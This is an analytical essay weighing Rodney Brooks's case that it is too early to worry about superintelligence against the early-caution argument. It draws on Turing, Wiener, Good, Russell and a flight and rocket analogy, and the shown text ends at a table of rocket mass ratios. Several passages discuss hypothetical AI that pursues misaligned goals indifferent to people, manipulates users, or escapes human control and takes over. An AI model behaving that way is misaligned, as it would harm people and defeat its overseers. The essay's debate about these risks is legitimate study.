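# Is it too early to worry about future machine intelligence? The forecasting dispute and the analogy with early flight

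## What "too early to worry" claims, and how the dispute began

Since the first electronic computers, researchers have argued about whether thinking machines could one day endanger the people who build them, and whether it is too early to ask. Some think any attempt to assess the danger, let alone act on it, is premature because nobody knows what far more capable machines will be able to do or when they will arrive. This is the too-early argument, and its best-known advocate is the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Others accept most of this uncertainty and agree that forecasts of such machines are unreliable, but think the risks deserve attention and some action now. This is the early-caution argument. Both sides often use the history of flight, from balloons to rockets, to support their case.

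The usual worry begins with engineers building human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do (many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI). Further work, some of it done by the machines, then leads to superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. If alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, turns out to be harder than the makers thought, people may be unable to stop a superintelligence that pursues something else. That is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No one has a reliable timeline forecast, a prediction of when machines will reach a given level of capability, and this does much to prolong the dispute.

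### Four claims in one phrase

Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is about as plain a statement of the too-early argument as one can find. Nobody calls today's embryonic space travel a catastrophic risk on the ground that future astronauts might bring home incurable diseases from distant solar systems, and people should regard AI the same way. The time to plan "is far off, if it ever comes at all". That sounds like a single claim, but it contains at least four:

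- Nobody can foresee what the machines will be able to do.
- Nobody can trust the dates.
- There is nothing useful to do yet.
- Attention now has a cost, because it comes out of the attention available for other problems.

People tend to assert these claims together, but any of them can be true while the others are false. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, thought that trends in chip-making gave a reasonable date for human-level computing power, about 2030. The same article quoted a passage whose author thought it impossible to guess how such machines would behave. A person can therefore trust a forecast date without knowing what the machines will be like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015), in *A Difficult Topic*, took roughly the opposite position. He wrote that there is little information about how far off superintelligence is, and recommended spreading probability broadly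 over possible dates. But he thought the problem of controlling it was clear enough to start on (for example, how to transfer human values to software), and he wanted able people in the field before the challenge took clearer shape.

There might be nothing useful to do even if everyone knew both the capabilities and the date, just as astronomers might know the day a comet will strike but have no rocket to stop it. But some precautions could be useful even if nobody knew the date. In *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a selection of short essays compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wrote that runaway self-improvement would take four steps: a system experiments on the world, finds simplifying structures, designs new algorithms and machines, and gives those new systems the autonomy and resources to repeat the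 process. Dietterich argued that only the last step is dangerous, and that engineers already know how to limit the resources a new system may use. That may be too optimistic, but limiting resources is a precaution that doesn't require a timeline forecast.

In the same selection, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan wrote that people may eventually have to worry about all-powerful machine intelligence, but first they need to worry about putting machines in charge of decisions that the machines lack the intelligence to make. This point about priorities would stand even if superintelligence were perfectly foreseeable. Someone might also accept the rest of the too-early argument but think that having a dozen philosophers work on the question takes almost no effort away from more urgent problems.

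A rough formula helps to show what each claim contributes. Early work is worth doing when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that dangerous machines arrive, *L* is the loss if they do, *r* is the share of the expected loss that early work would prevent, and *c* is the cost of the work, including whatever else the same people could have done. If there is nothing useful to do yet, *r* is zero and the matter is closed. If attention is expensive enough, *c* wins. But if nobody can foresee the capabilities or trust the dates, then *p* and *L* are merely unknown, and an inequality with unknowns in it is not thereby false. To get from "we do not know" to "we should not act" takes a further premise about how to behave in ignorance, and supporters of the too-early argument often leave that premise out.

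People who say it is too early to worry also tend to switch between "nobody can yet assess the risk" and "the risk is small". These claims are in some tension, because someone who holds that nobody can put a number on the risk cannot consistently put a low number on it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, called true AI "utterly implausible". The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, whom LaGrandeur (2020) quotes in *How safe is our reliance on AI, and should we regulate it?*, thinks the brain is not computable and calls the idea of machines surpassing human capacity "total baloney". Both are confident assessments. If Nicolelis is right, there will never be a time to start worrying, so "too early" is the wrong phrase.

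The Oxford University Press essay has a similar problem, because its case that planning can wait rests on a timeline forecast. In 1952 the mathematician Alan Turing said that a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his test for thinking, and the essay sees "no reason to doubt" this. That forecast was a poor one to trust, since only a year earlier Turing had thought it probable that by the end of the twentieth century people would find it extremely hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's. Chatbots that can pass for people in typed conversation arrived in the 2020s.

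### Early warnings, 1951 to 2000

People worried about machine intelligence before there were computers. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), starts his timeline of the worry in 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and recommended, perhaps not very seriously, destroying them all. Newspapers took up the theme when electronic computers appeared in the 1940s. *Mocking AI Panic* (Proudfoot, 2015) quotes predictions that "the controlled monster" was about to become "the monster in control" and that people would sink to "degenerate serfs".

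Proudfoot argues that Turing foresaw such fears and made fun of them. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines down by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species ought to feel greatly humbled, and added that the pig or the rat threatened a similar humiliation. The comparison is certainly a joke, but Turing went on to say that people have lived with pigs and rats for so long, without the animals growing much cleverer, that nobody worries about them, whereas "this new danger is much closer". He thought that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a proper cause of anxiety. Proudfoot grants that the humour had a serious edge, but in the full text Turing seems mostly serious.

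The rest of the talk explains why Turing could worry about machine intelligence while knowing so little about how to program it. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can imitate any other calculating machine. If a brain is a calculating machine of this kind, then a large enough computer (Turing guessed at least a hundred times the size of the one at Manchester) could imitate a brain. Nobody had the program, and Turing admitted that very little research had gone into finding it. Both sides of the later dispute quote Turing, who gave a reason for thinking machine intelligence possible and a very loose date, but no plan for doing anything about it.

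The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was more troubled and more specific. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), as LaGrandeur recounts, Wiener complained that modern people had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", and would accept a machine's decisions without asking much about the principles behind them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener turned this into an argument about speed. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, checkers programs of the day could beat their programmers. Wiener allowed that people might always be able to understand such a machine eventually, but this could be long after it had finished its task. A bottle factory with orders to maximize output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that production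 should have stopped months earlier. Wiener therefore argued, in terms close to how people now state the alignment problem, that anyone using a machine too fast to interrupt should check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just something that resembles it.

Wiener's argument requires only a machine that acts faster than its owners can understand it, in a setting where they cannot undo the result. It does not depend on human-level AI or a forecast date. Some of his friends expected master-level chess programs in 10 to 25 years, but Wiener declined to make any such prediction. His grimmest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity first.

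The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the argument that machine intelligence could advance suddenly. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and repeating the process would produce an "intelligence explosion". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Gizmodo points out that most quotations omit this condition. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. According to quotations collected by organism.earth, he also thought, wrongly, that it was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century.

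Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, proposed founding an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser quotes Good's reasoning, which summarizes the early-caution argument: even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that "it is not too early to entertain the possibility". Good hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. Supporters of the too-early argument can fairly say that 1970 was about half a century too early, and that the association would have spent decades discussing machines little like the ones that came. The reply is that Good had expressly allowed for the chance being small, and that a discussion group takes few resources.

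Joy's article of 2000 went beyond asking for discussion and called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies altogether. Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had believed until the previous year that the steady improvement of chips might stall around 2010. News of progress in molecular electronics convinced him that by 2030 engineers could build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the day. Genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) worried him as much as robots did, since the products of all three might copy themselves. He suggested that if extinction was even a possible outcome, people should proceed with great caution. The sceptics have a point about his timing, since he expected molecular electronics to mature within the decade and it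 did not.

However, one episode in the article suggests the opposite. In 1989 Joy warned about the dangers of nanotechnology at a conference. Physicists then persuaded him that it would not work any time soon, if at all, and he turned to other things, in practice treating "not soon" as "not at all". When he returned to the subject ten years later, he was dismayed at how little he remembered of the dangers he had once read about.

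### The public dispute of 2014 and 2015

Until 2014, mostly specialists and novelists discussed this question. That year, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people might be very hard to control and that work on controlling it should come first. The physicist Stephen Hawking, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two other physicists, wrote in a newspaper piece that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes", and in January 2015 he gave 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, which studies such risks.

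Prescott (2015) soon replied to Hawking in *No Need to Panic*, arguing that the day when people create such dangerous AI is far off. In the same month, the website Edge published nearly 200 short essays from both camps under the title *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Brooks wrote there that the fears were "not even remotely well grounded", and compared the people who held them to someone who sees a more efficient car engine and concludes that warp drives are around the corner. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, objected to the idea that intelligence is an all-purpose superpower. He was pretty sure that a mind a thousand times faster than a person's would still have no solution for the Middle East. His objection would be a reason to think the risk smaller at any date.

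The physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that thinking machines were unlikely in the foreseeable future. If he was wrong, he argued, his thoughts on the question were irrelevant, and if he was right, the question itself was irrelevant. This shows only that Dyson had no need to think about the subject. It gives people who expect such machines no reason to stop thinking about them.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, agreed with the sceptics that human-level AI was not imminent, and thought the remaining problems would take a generation of talented researchers to solve. But they welcomed the delay because it would give the field time to work on safety and ethics. They and Brooks largely agreed about how far off human-level AI was, but disagreed about what to do in the meantime.

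In March 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made a comparison that people still repeat. He said that he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. The joke suggests that the problem is distant, that nothing can be done about it, and that only someone with too much free time would try. Its weakness is that overpopulation happens slowly. Settlers on Mars would see it coming for decades and could respond as it developed, whereas Wiener and Good had each given a reason to expect that machines might leave much less time. Anyone who finds those reasons unconvincing will find Ng's comparison apt.

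In late 2015, a Slashdot reader summarized a Washington Post article under the title *The AI Anxiety*. The reader wrote that "actual experts" dismissed the worries as premature, "and not just slightly premature", and that "superstupidity" might be the better thing to fear. But the experts were less united than that, since Russell and the founders of DeepMind were also experts and did not dismiss the worries.

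By December 2026, the heads of several leading AI laboratories, including Hassabis, had called for slower development, and many of their employees had asked for government help in pacing it. Other researchers still call the fear misplaced.

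## Rodney Brooks's case that the fears rest on bad prediction

Brooks has worked on AI for more than forty years, and much of what he writes about its future comes from knowing how hard it is to make a robot do anything. He was born in Australia, directed the main AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) until 2007, and co-founded iRobot, the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, calls Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name seminal. In that paper, Brooks argued that a robot could behave intelligently by reacting directly to the world, without keeping an internal model of it. Hiltzik, in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, writes that Brooks is "nothing like a Luddite". Fernholz, in *He's the Godfather of Modern Robotics*, quotes Brooks on his method, which is to find something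 that everyone in a field silently assumes and negate it. In 2014, many people were starting to assume that superintelligence was coming.

### The essays of 2014 and 2015

Brooks's first reply, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), argued that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI appearing in the next few hundred years. He thought people had taken real progress in one technique, deep learning, for progress towards a machine with intentions. Deep learning trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. It could teach a machine to recognize a picture of a cat, but the machine would not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it would not want anything.

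Brooks offered his own product, the Roomba, as evidence, writing that it had perhaps more volition than any other robot in the world. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that has moved, avoids falling down stairs, and circles over a dirty patch until its sensors no longer detect grit. Yet it doesn't distinguish between a person and any other obstacle, and it has no concept of a house. Brooks argued that a machine would need a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them before it could successfully do evil. He thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of flight. He expected that all of it would most likely take centuries, though with spectacular luck, thirty years might produce a machine with the intentionality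 of a lizard. He called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time".

The same essay calls the time scale "a completely open question" and cites a study of 95 earlier predictions to show that everyone is guessing. That seems right, but it means the estimate of "centuries" is also a guess.

Brooks also argues against the fear of malicious machines, which was never the main worry. In a forum discussion from the same year, *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, one commenter agreed that nobody is likely to build an intentionally evil machine, but noted that Brooks had not directly addressed machines that don't care about people. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, bankrupts its owner by following orders, without any ill will. Another participant in the discussion called Brooks "a little glib" but agreed with most of what he said, and thought safety research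 was probably mostly premature.

In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015), his contribution to the Edge collection, Brooks called this confusion mistaking performance for competence. Performance is how well a machine does a particular task, and competence is the wider ability we would expect of a person who did the task equally well. Chess programs on laptops outrank every human player who has ever lived, but they cannot explain why a type of move is good, and they can teach people only by playing against them. An image labeller of the time could correctly report a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might have given the same label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it would have been no help in telling a robot where to hold a bottle. Inferring competence from performance is also the mistake behind his remark about car engines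 and warp drives.

This was a good description of the systems of 2015 and a useful warning against reading too much into a demonstration, but it is a weaker reason for calm. Brooks recounts that backpropagation, the learning method underlying deep learning, took thirty years to succeed, and that many researchers had been sure it had no future. In EconTalk's *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he added that the 1980s had produced perhaps a hundred similar ideas, and that nobody could tell which would work. If researchers could not predict deep learning's success, it's hard to see how they could be confident that the next such success is far away.

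### Four scenarios and seven errors

Brooks set out the full case in September 2017, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017). He begins with four things people predict.

- **Human-level AI.** Brooks thinks it possible in principle, and says he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But people may not be clever enough to build it, and he puts it much further off than most pundits do.
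- **The singularity.** This is roughly Good's intelligence explosion, with results that nobody can foresee. Brooks compares it to a religion. No program in 2017 could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which was fair in 2017 and is no longer true.
- **Misaligned values.** Very capable machines pursue goals that people do not share. Brooks suspects that researchers found an interesting problem and then promoted it as an urgent one.
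- **Hostile machines.** They take an active dislike to people and set out to destroy them. Brooks calls this "even wronger".

He then lists seven errors and labels each with the scenarios where he thinks it does the most damage. The judgements about the errors in the last column of the table are not Brooks's.

| Error | Scenarios Brooks aims it at | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Over- and underestimating | All four | Dates |
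| Imagining magic | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines | Size of the danger |
| Performance versus competence | Human-level AI, singularity, misaligned values | Mostly dates |
| Suitcase words | Human-level AI, singularity | Neither, directly |
| Exponentials | Human-level AI and, above all, the singularity | Dates |
| Hollywood scenarios | Misaligned values, hostile machines | Size of the danger |
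| Speed of deployment | Singularity, misaligned values, hostile machines | Dates, and partly size |

### Errors about dates

Brooks applies Amara's law, the futurist Roy Amara's claim that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His example is GPS. The US military launched the first satellites in 1978 to place bombs accurately. Officials nearly cancelled the programme several times, and the armed forces did not generally trust it until the early 2000s. GPS now synchronizes the electricity grid, guides airliners, tracks people on parole and helps farmers decide which seed to plant where. Brooks thinks that people are overestimating AI in the short run, as they did in the 1960s and the 1980s.

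But under Amara's law, people also underestimate a technology's long-run effects, and Brooks says this most likely applies to AI as well. If it does, people have a reason to think harder about the long run. One listener to the EconTalk interview was uneasy that Brooks warned against underestimating distant effects while dismissing distant harms because of current limitations.

His attack on "exponentialism" is better. Many people in computing grew up with Moore's law, under which the number of components on a chip doubled every year or two, and came to expect everything else to do the same. Brooks once made this mistake, or at least a sales pitch out of it. Between 2003 and 2007, the music storage that about 400 dollars would buy in an iPod went from 10 gigabytes to 20, 40, 80 and 160. Extending the line,

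memory in year *t* = 10 × 2^(*t* − 2003) gigabytes,

gives roughly 160,000 gigabytes for 2017. The best iPod that year had 128. Once the device could hold anybody's whole record collection, customers stopped asking for more. Exponential growth can also hit a physical limit, as chips were then doing, or it may never have been exponential in the first place. Brooks thinks AI belongs in this last category, because deep learning was an isolated event and no law says how often such events occur.

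The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had made a similar point in *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). He argued that accelerating progress doesn't show we will reach a goal soon if we don't know what work remains. That is correct, but the same uncertainty also prevents us from concluding that we won't. Moore's law is a slightly awkward example for Brooks, since Moore extrapolated ten years ahead from four data points and the trend lasted fifty. Good's argument relied only on machines designing better machines, not on chips getting faster.

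Brooks's experience in factories most strongly supports his argument that new technology is deployed slowly. The American air force still flies B-52 bombers from the early 1960s and plans to keep them until at least 2040. Factories run on programmable logic controllers, devices that date from 1968 and still imitate the electromechanical relays they replaced. A major manufacturer told Brooks that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. On the day he wrote about these controllers, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain them. He calls the idea of a machine commandeering the world's factories to make paper clips "a nutty fantasy" because people will be worrying about the physical wiring for decades.

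Brooks still holds this view. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), he writes that people go badly wrong by jumping between different time scales of development and deployment. He says that just getting from a new research idea to a solid laboratory demonstration takes ten to twenty years. He has also put his own forecasts to the same test as those of the people he criticizes, by publishing long tables of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He retired them in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

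The deployment argument reduces the danger somewhat, because a machine cannot quickly seize equipment that isn't connected to a network. It applies much less to software. Brooks says that web companies release new features almost hourly, since another copy costs them next to nothing. A dangerous program could do a great deal through computers, bank accounts and people it persuaded before it needed equipment that isn't networked.

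### What today's machines can and cannot do

The 2017 essay repeats the distinction between performance and competence, using the example of a photograph of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe the picture can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether you can eat one, and whether a three-month-old baby could play. The image-labelling systems of the time could answer none of these questions. In the EconTalk interview, Brooks compared people who saw such systems as steps towards superintelligence to people who watch someone building ladders and announce that the Moon is getting closer.

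Brooks thought they made this mistake because none of them had ever worked in AI. This was false. In the comments below the interview, Robert Wiblin named several AI researchers who shared the fears, including Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, and Hassabis and Legg of DeepMind. Wiblin also quoted a survey of researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, in which 48 per cent wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI and 12 per cent wanted less. Another commenter pointed out that 63 per cent of those researchers thought the problem Russell describes was less valuable to work on than other problems in the field.

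Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called words with many meanings "suitcase words," and "learn" is one of them. Learning to use chopsticks is nothing like learning the tune of a song, and machine learning does not closely resemble either. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it had a team of more than 100 scientists behind it, and Lee had no comparable support. Brooks added that AlphaGo could not adapt to a small change in the rules, as a good human player can.

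A reader wrote that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, had reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi within 24 hours, starting from only the rules, and asked whether a small change in the rules would affect such a program. Brooks replied that today's systems do not learn anything like the way a person does. He may well be right, but the reader had asked what the program could do, not how it does it. The danger depends on what a program can do, and a chess program can outsmart people without any idea that it is doing so.

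Brooks has a better answer in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote after chatbots had become popular. He contrasts chess, a closed world where no unexpected piece can appear on the board, with driving, where people meet blizzards, tumbleweeds and loose sheets of styrofoam. People cope with these using abilities that have nothing to do with driving. A machine without such general abilities needs separate training for each of a million rare events. So a system that performs brilliantly in the setting it was trained for may be helpless outside it, and would be poorly equipped to take over the world. This argument is less reassuring if machines become more general. Brooks insisted in the same piece that language models "do not reason", a judgement that later models have made very hard to defend.

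Brooks concludes that engineers should take precautions now by putting boxes around AI systems and controlling where people use them, because brittle systems might otherwise cause economic and perhaps safety upheavals.

### Newton and the iPhone

Brooks's argument about magic starts from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's law that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Suppose that a time machine brings Isaac Newton to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and someone hands him an iPhone. It glows in vivid colours, plays church music that he recognizes, and shows him the pages of his own annotated copy of the *Principia*. Newton was one of the cleverest people who ever lived, but he could not explain the phone at all, so he could not tell what its limits were. He might expect it to work forever, as a prism does, because he would not know about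 charging, and he might wonder if it could turn lead into gold.

Brooks says that whenever he mentions some limit in debates about superintelligence, his opponents tell him he does not understand how powerful the machine will be. "That is not an argument," he writes, and he is right. If the answer to every objection is that the machine will be clever enough to get around it, no evidence could count against the claim.

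However, Newton could underestimate the phone as well as overestimate it. Brooks also asks if Newton would guess that it could let him talk to people anywhere in the world, and presumably he would not. A sceptical friend who assured Newton that no such device could carry a voice to China would have known as little as he did, and would have been wrong. Ignorance of a technology's limits is a reason to doubt both confident alarm and confident calm, but Brooks applies it only to the alarm. He writes that the properties of human-level AI are "completely unknown", yet in the same essay he makes claims about them, saying that such machines will arrive gradually and that one particular kind of misaligned machine could never exist in any version of the real world.

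Brooks also writes that nothing in the universe is without limit. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, lists a very similar argument among those that hardly merit refutation. The machine only has to be much more capable than the people trying to control it, not unlimited.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more careful argument from ignorance in *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias. He objects that we are very far from knowing even the rough outlines of such distant systems, which might, for instance, consist of many small specialized services. He thinks Russell has not come close to justifying the large changes he asks for. On Hanson's argument, safeguards designed now may be designed for the wrong thing, though the machines could still be dangerous.

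A reader of the 2017 essay worried that similar reasoning would dismiss global warming. Brooks answered that global warming has data behind it, whereas there is "no evidence at all" that superintelligent machines are possible. He added, reasonably, that people who fear every horrible future they can imagine will end up unable to act. But his claim about evidence is too strong. He told another reader that people are machines made of biomolecules, and that in principle engineers could perhaps build machines as intelligent as people. To rule out anything more intelligent, he would need some reason to think that the human brain is the best that physics allows.

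Brooks quotes another of Clarke's laws: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says that it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. Brooks remarks that he should probably be wary of the second part himself, since he is much more conservative than some others about how quickly AI will advance. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applied the first part to Russell, who was only 58 but certainly distinguished, and who says that superintelligence is possible. An adage doesn't settle the question, and Brooks says only that human-level AI is far away, not that it is impossible. The second part would apply to his claim about the paper clips, where he does say "never".

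### Will there be time to adapt?

Brooks argues that "Hollywood scenarios" wrongly imagine today's world with only one thing changed. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a family has a walking, talking robot that serves breakfast, but the father still reads a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, the detective calls an almost perfect artificial human from a coin-operated pay phone. Real technologies arrive together and change the world as they come, and Brooks told EconTalk that nobody builds a 747 by accident.

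Brooks concludes from this that evil superintelligences would come only after a long series of other machines. Arrogant and unpleasant machines will come first, then quite annoying ones, then really grumpy ones, and then machines somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent than the superintelligences. He says people will adjust both the machines and the world along the way. "We won't let it go that way," he said in the interview. He admits that there may be challenges, but not sudden ones.

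This is probably the best argument in the essay, and it would matter even if superintelligence were close. Most technologies have become safer as people used them and fixed what went wrong. But the argument holds only if machines improve slowly enough for people to respond, weaker machines show the fault that makes stronger ones dangerous, and people act when they see it.

Most researchers seem to have agreed with Brooks about speed, though not with complete confidence. The median respondent in the survey that Wiblin quoted gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of reaching human level. Brooks accepts that neglected areas of AI research may produce "a rapid step increase in performance".

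The second condition is harder to meet. Bad temper would be easy to notice in a weak machine, so the argument about grumpy machines is a decent reply to people who fear hostile ones, but a badly chosen goal may just look like a nuisance. Brooks describes buying an airline ticket and then, for days, seeing ads for tickets to the same city on every web page. He doesn't treat this as a warning, and blames a poorly designed evaluation function, the part of a program that scores how well it is doing. Russell sees the same sort of fault in social media algorithms that learn to get more clicks by manipulating what people want. If he is right, annoying machines already exist, and it is not clear that people have learned enough from them.

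GPS is also an awkward example for Brooks. By his own account, society came to rely on it so heavily that without it people would be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead". Nobody planned this dependence, which grew in plain view over decades as each new use made sense. And "we won't let it go that way" is a prediction that somebody will be paying attention, which is more or less what the people who worry early are asking for.

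### Paper clips and horses

Brooks addresses misaligned values most directly through a thought experiment in which a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. He thinks no such machine could ever exist, because a machine clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing the people who had set its goal.

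A reader objected in the comments that the facts about how to achieve a goal need not overlap with the facts about how to keep people alive and happy. Brooks replied that they must, because the machine would have to trick people into giving up things they wanted to keep, and to do that it would need to understand what they want and need. The reader conceded the point but answered that there was still "no impetus for the AI to care". The exchange ended there. The reader had the stronger argument, because a machine could understand what people want without caring whether they get it, just as a swindler can understand a widow's hopes and use them to take her savings.

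Russell makes the same reply at more length. He relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17. The paper-clip machine may know that its plan causes problems for people, but the problems are "none of its concern". Russell calls such behaviour inevitable, but only given the way Brooks sets up the case. If the best plan for reaching the goal harms people, and nothing in the goal mentions the harm, a machine that pursues only that goal will carry out the plan. This does not show that anyone will build such a machine.

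Part of Brooks's argument still holds. If a machine understands what people meant, engineers might be able to build it to act on that understanding, without having to write down every human value. That could make alignment considerably easier, but somebody would still have to design the machine that way and check that it had worked.

Brooks sees little hope of proving much about a large AI system, since even large teams working for years, he says, cannot prove that a program of 1,000 lines is safe from hackers. He finds this less alarming than it sounds, because people have lived and worked with horses for thousands of years with "not a single theorem about horses", even though horses are autonomous, have desires of their own and are much stronger than people.

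The comparison with horses works well against anyone who thinks that only a mathematical proof of safety is enough. People made horses useful and reasonably safe with breeding, training, fences and a lot of experience, and they may be able to manage many AI systems in similar ways. Horses still kicked people, but the damage was local, and the survivors learned to avoid it.

The comparison with horses works badly against the fear of superintelligence, because people control horses by being cleverer than they are. Horses, like Turing's pigs and rats, are not growing much cleverer. They do not design better horses or study how to escape. A closer comparison might be the chimpanzee, which Russell counts among the species that survive only because people allow it. If machines become much more intelligent than we are, we will be in the position of the horses, which could not prove anything about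 how people would behave.

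## The analogy with balloons, aeroplanes and rockets

A flight analogy compares the present stage of AI with a stage in the history of balloons, aeroplanes or rockets. Brooks's joke about ladders and the Moon was close to one, and he expanded it in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* (Brooks, 2020). He writes there that in surveys of experts he usually expects human-level AI to take ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic person does. He offers the analogy as a justification, but says, "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." That is legitimate, since a good comparison can make a belief clearer. But the comparison is not what persuaded Brooks, and a reader who starts with other beliefs needs a further reason to accept it.

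### Brooks's aeroplanes and the Moon

In this version of the analogy, AI research from 1956 onwards corresponds to early flight in hot-air balloons, tethered kites and gliders. Deep learning, about ten years before Brooks wrote, corresponds to the engine light enough to make powered flight possible. Reaching human-level AI corresponds to reaching the Moon. Engineers could keep improving winged aircraft for another hundred years without getting there, because someone would have to invent the rocket, which works on different principles.

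Brooks thinks present-day AI will have enormous economic, cultural and geopolitical effects, many of which nobody can guess yet. Aeroplanes affected war within two decades and had completely transformed it within four. They sped up letters of credit, later carried bluefin tuna around the world, and eventually brought crowds of tourists to Inca citadels, which Brooks doubts either Wright brother foresaw. He also thinks the technology is far from finished. The aeroplanes of 1910 were for daredevils, and no modern engine works like those of 1903 or even 1920. He expects that deep learning, too, will one day look quaint, barely viable and very wasteful of energy.

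The conclusion about large effects makes the analogy less comforting. No aeroplane has reached the Moon, but forty years after the Wrights' first flight, bombers were destroying cities. If present AI is like early aviation, it could do a great deal of harm without becoming human-level AI. Brooks would probably agree, since he wants precautions against brittle systems. So the analogy supports the too-early argument only for dangers that require AI at or above human level.

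The dates in the history of flight also count against Brooks's argument. He says the analogy captures why he is uneasy with predictions of "just two, or three, or seven decades" for human-level AI. But astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, 66 years after the first powered flight. If deep learning was the engine, and it arrived around 2010, the same interval would put the equivalent of the Moon landing in about 2076, which is within seven decades. Rocketry also did not depend on the aeroplane maturing first, since the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published its basic equation in 1903, the year the Wrights flew. Brooks could fairly answer that he never meant the pace of aviation to carry over, but then the analogy implies only that another invention is necessary and gives no estimate of how long it will take.

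### The depth of the gravity well

Brooks's more interesting argument for a long wait, which he calls "the real kicker", is that we don't know how deep our gravity well is, meaning how hard it is to leave the planet we happen to live on. If Earth had the same density but twice the diameter, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit. If it were 32,000 miles across, about four times its real diameter, chemical rockets might never be enough. Brooks gives no calculation.

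At a fixed density, a planet's mass grows with the cube of its radius *R*. Surface gravity is proportional to mass divided by *R*², so it grows in proportion to *R*. The speed of a low orbit is the square root of surface gravity times radius, so it also grows in proportion to *R*. Tsiolkovsky's equation then says how much rocket the journey takes:

mass ratio = *e*^(required speed / exhaust speed)

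The mass ratio is the rocket's mass at launch divided by its mass once the propellant is gone. A rocket needs about 9.4 kilometres per second to reach orbit from Earth, including the speed it loses to gravity and air resistance. A typical chemical rocket's exhaust leaves at about 3.5 kilometres per second. The results below assume that the whole required speed grows in proportion to the planet's radius.

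| Planet's diameter | Speed needed (km/s) | Mass ratio | What reaches orbit from each tonne at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Earth's | 4.7 | 4 | 260 kg |
| Earth's | 9.4 | 15 | 68 kg |
| Twice Earth's | 18.8 | 215 | 4.6 kg |
| Four times Earth's | 37.6 | 46,000 | 22 g |

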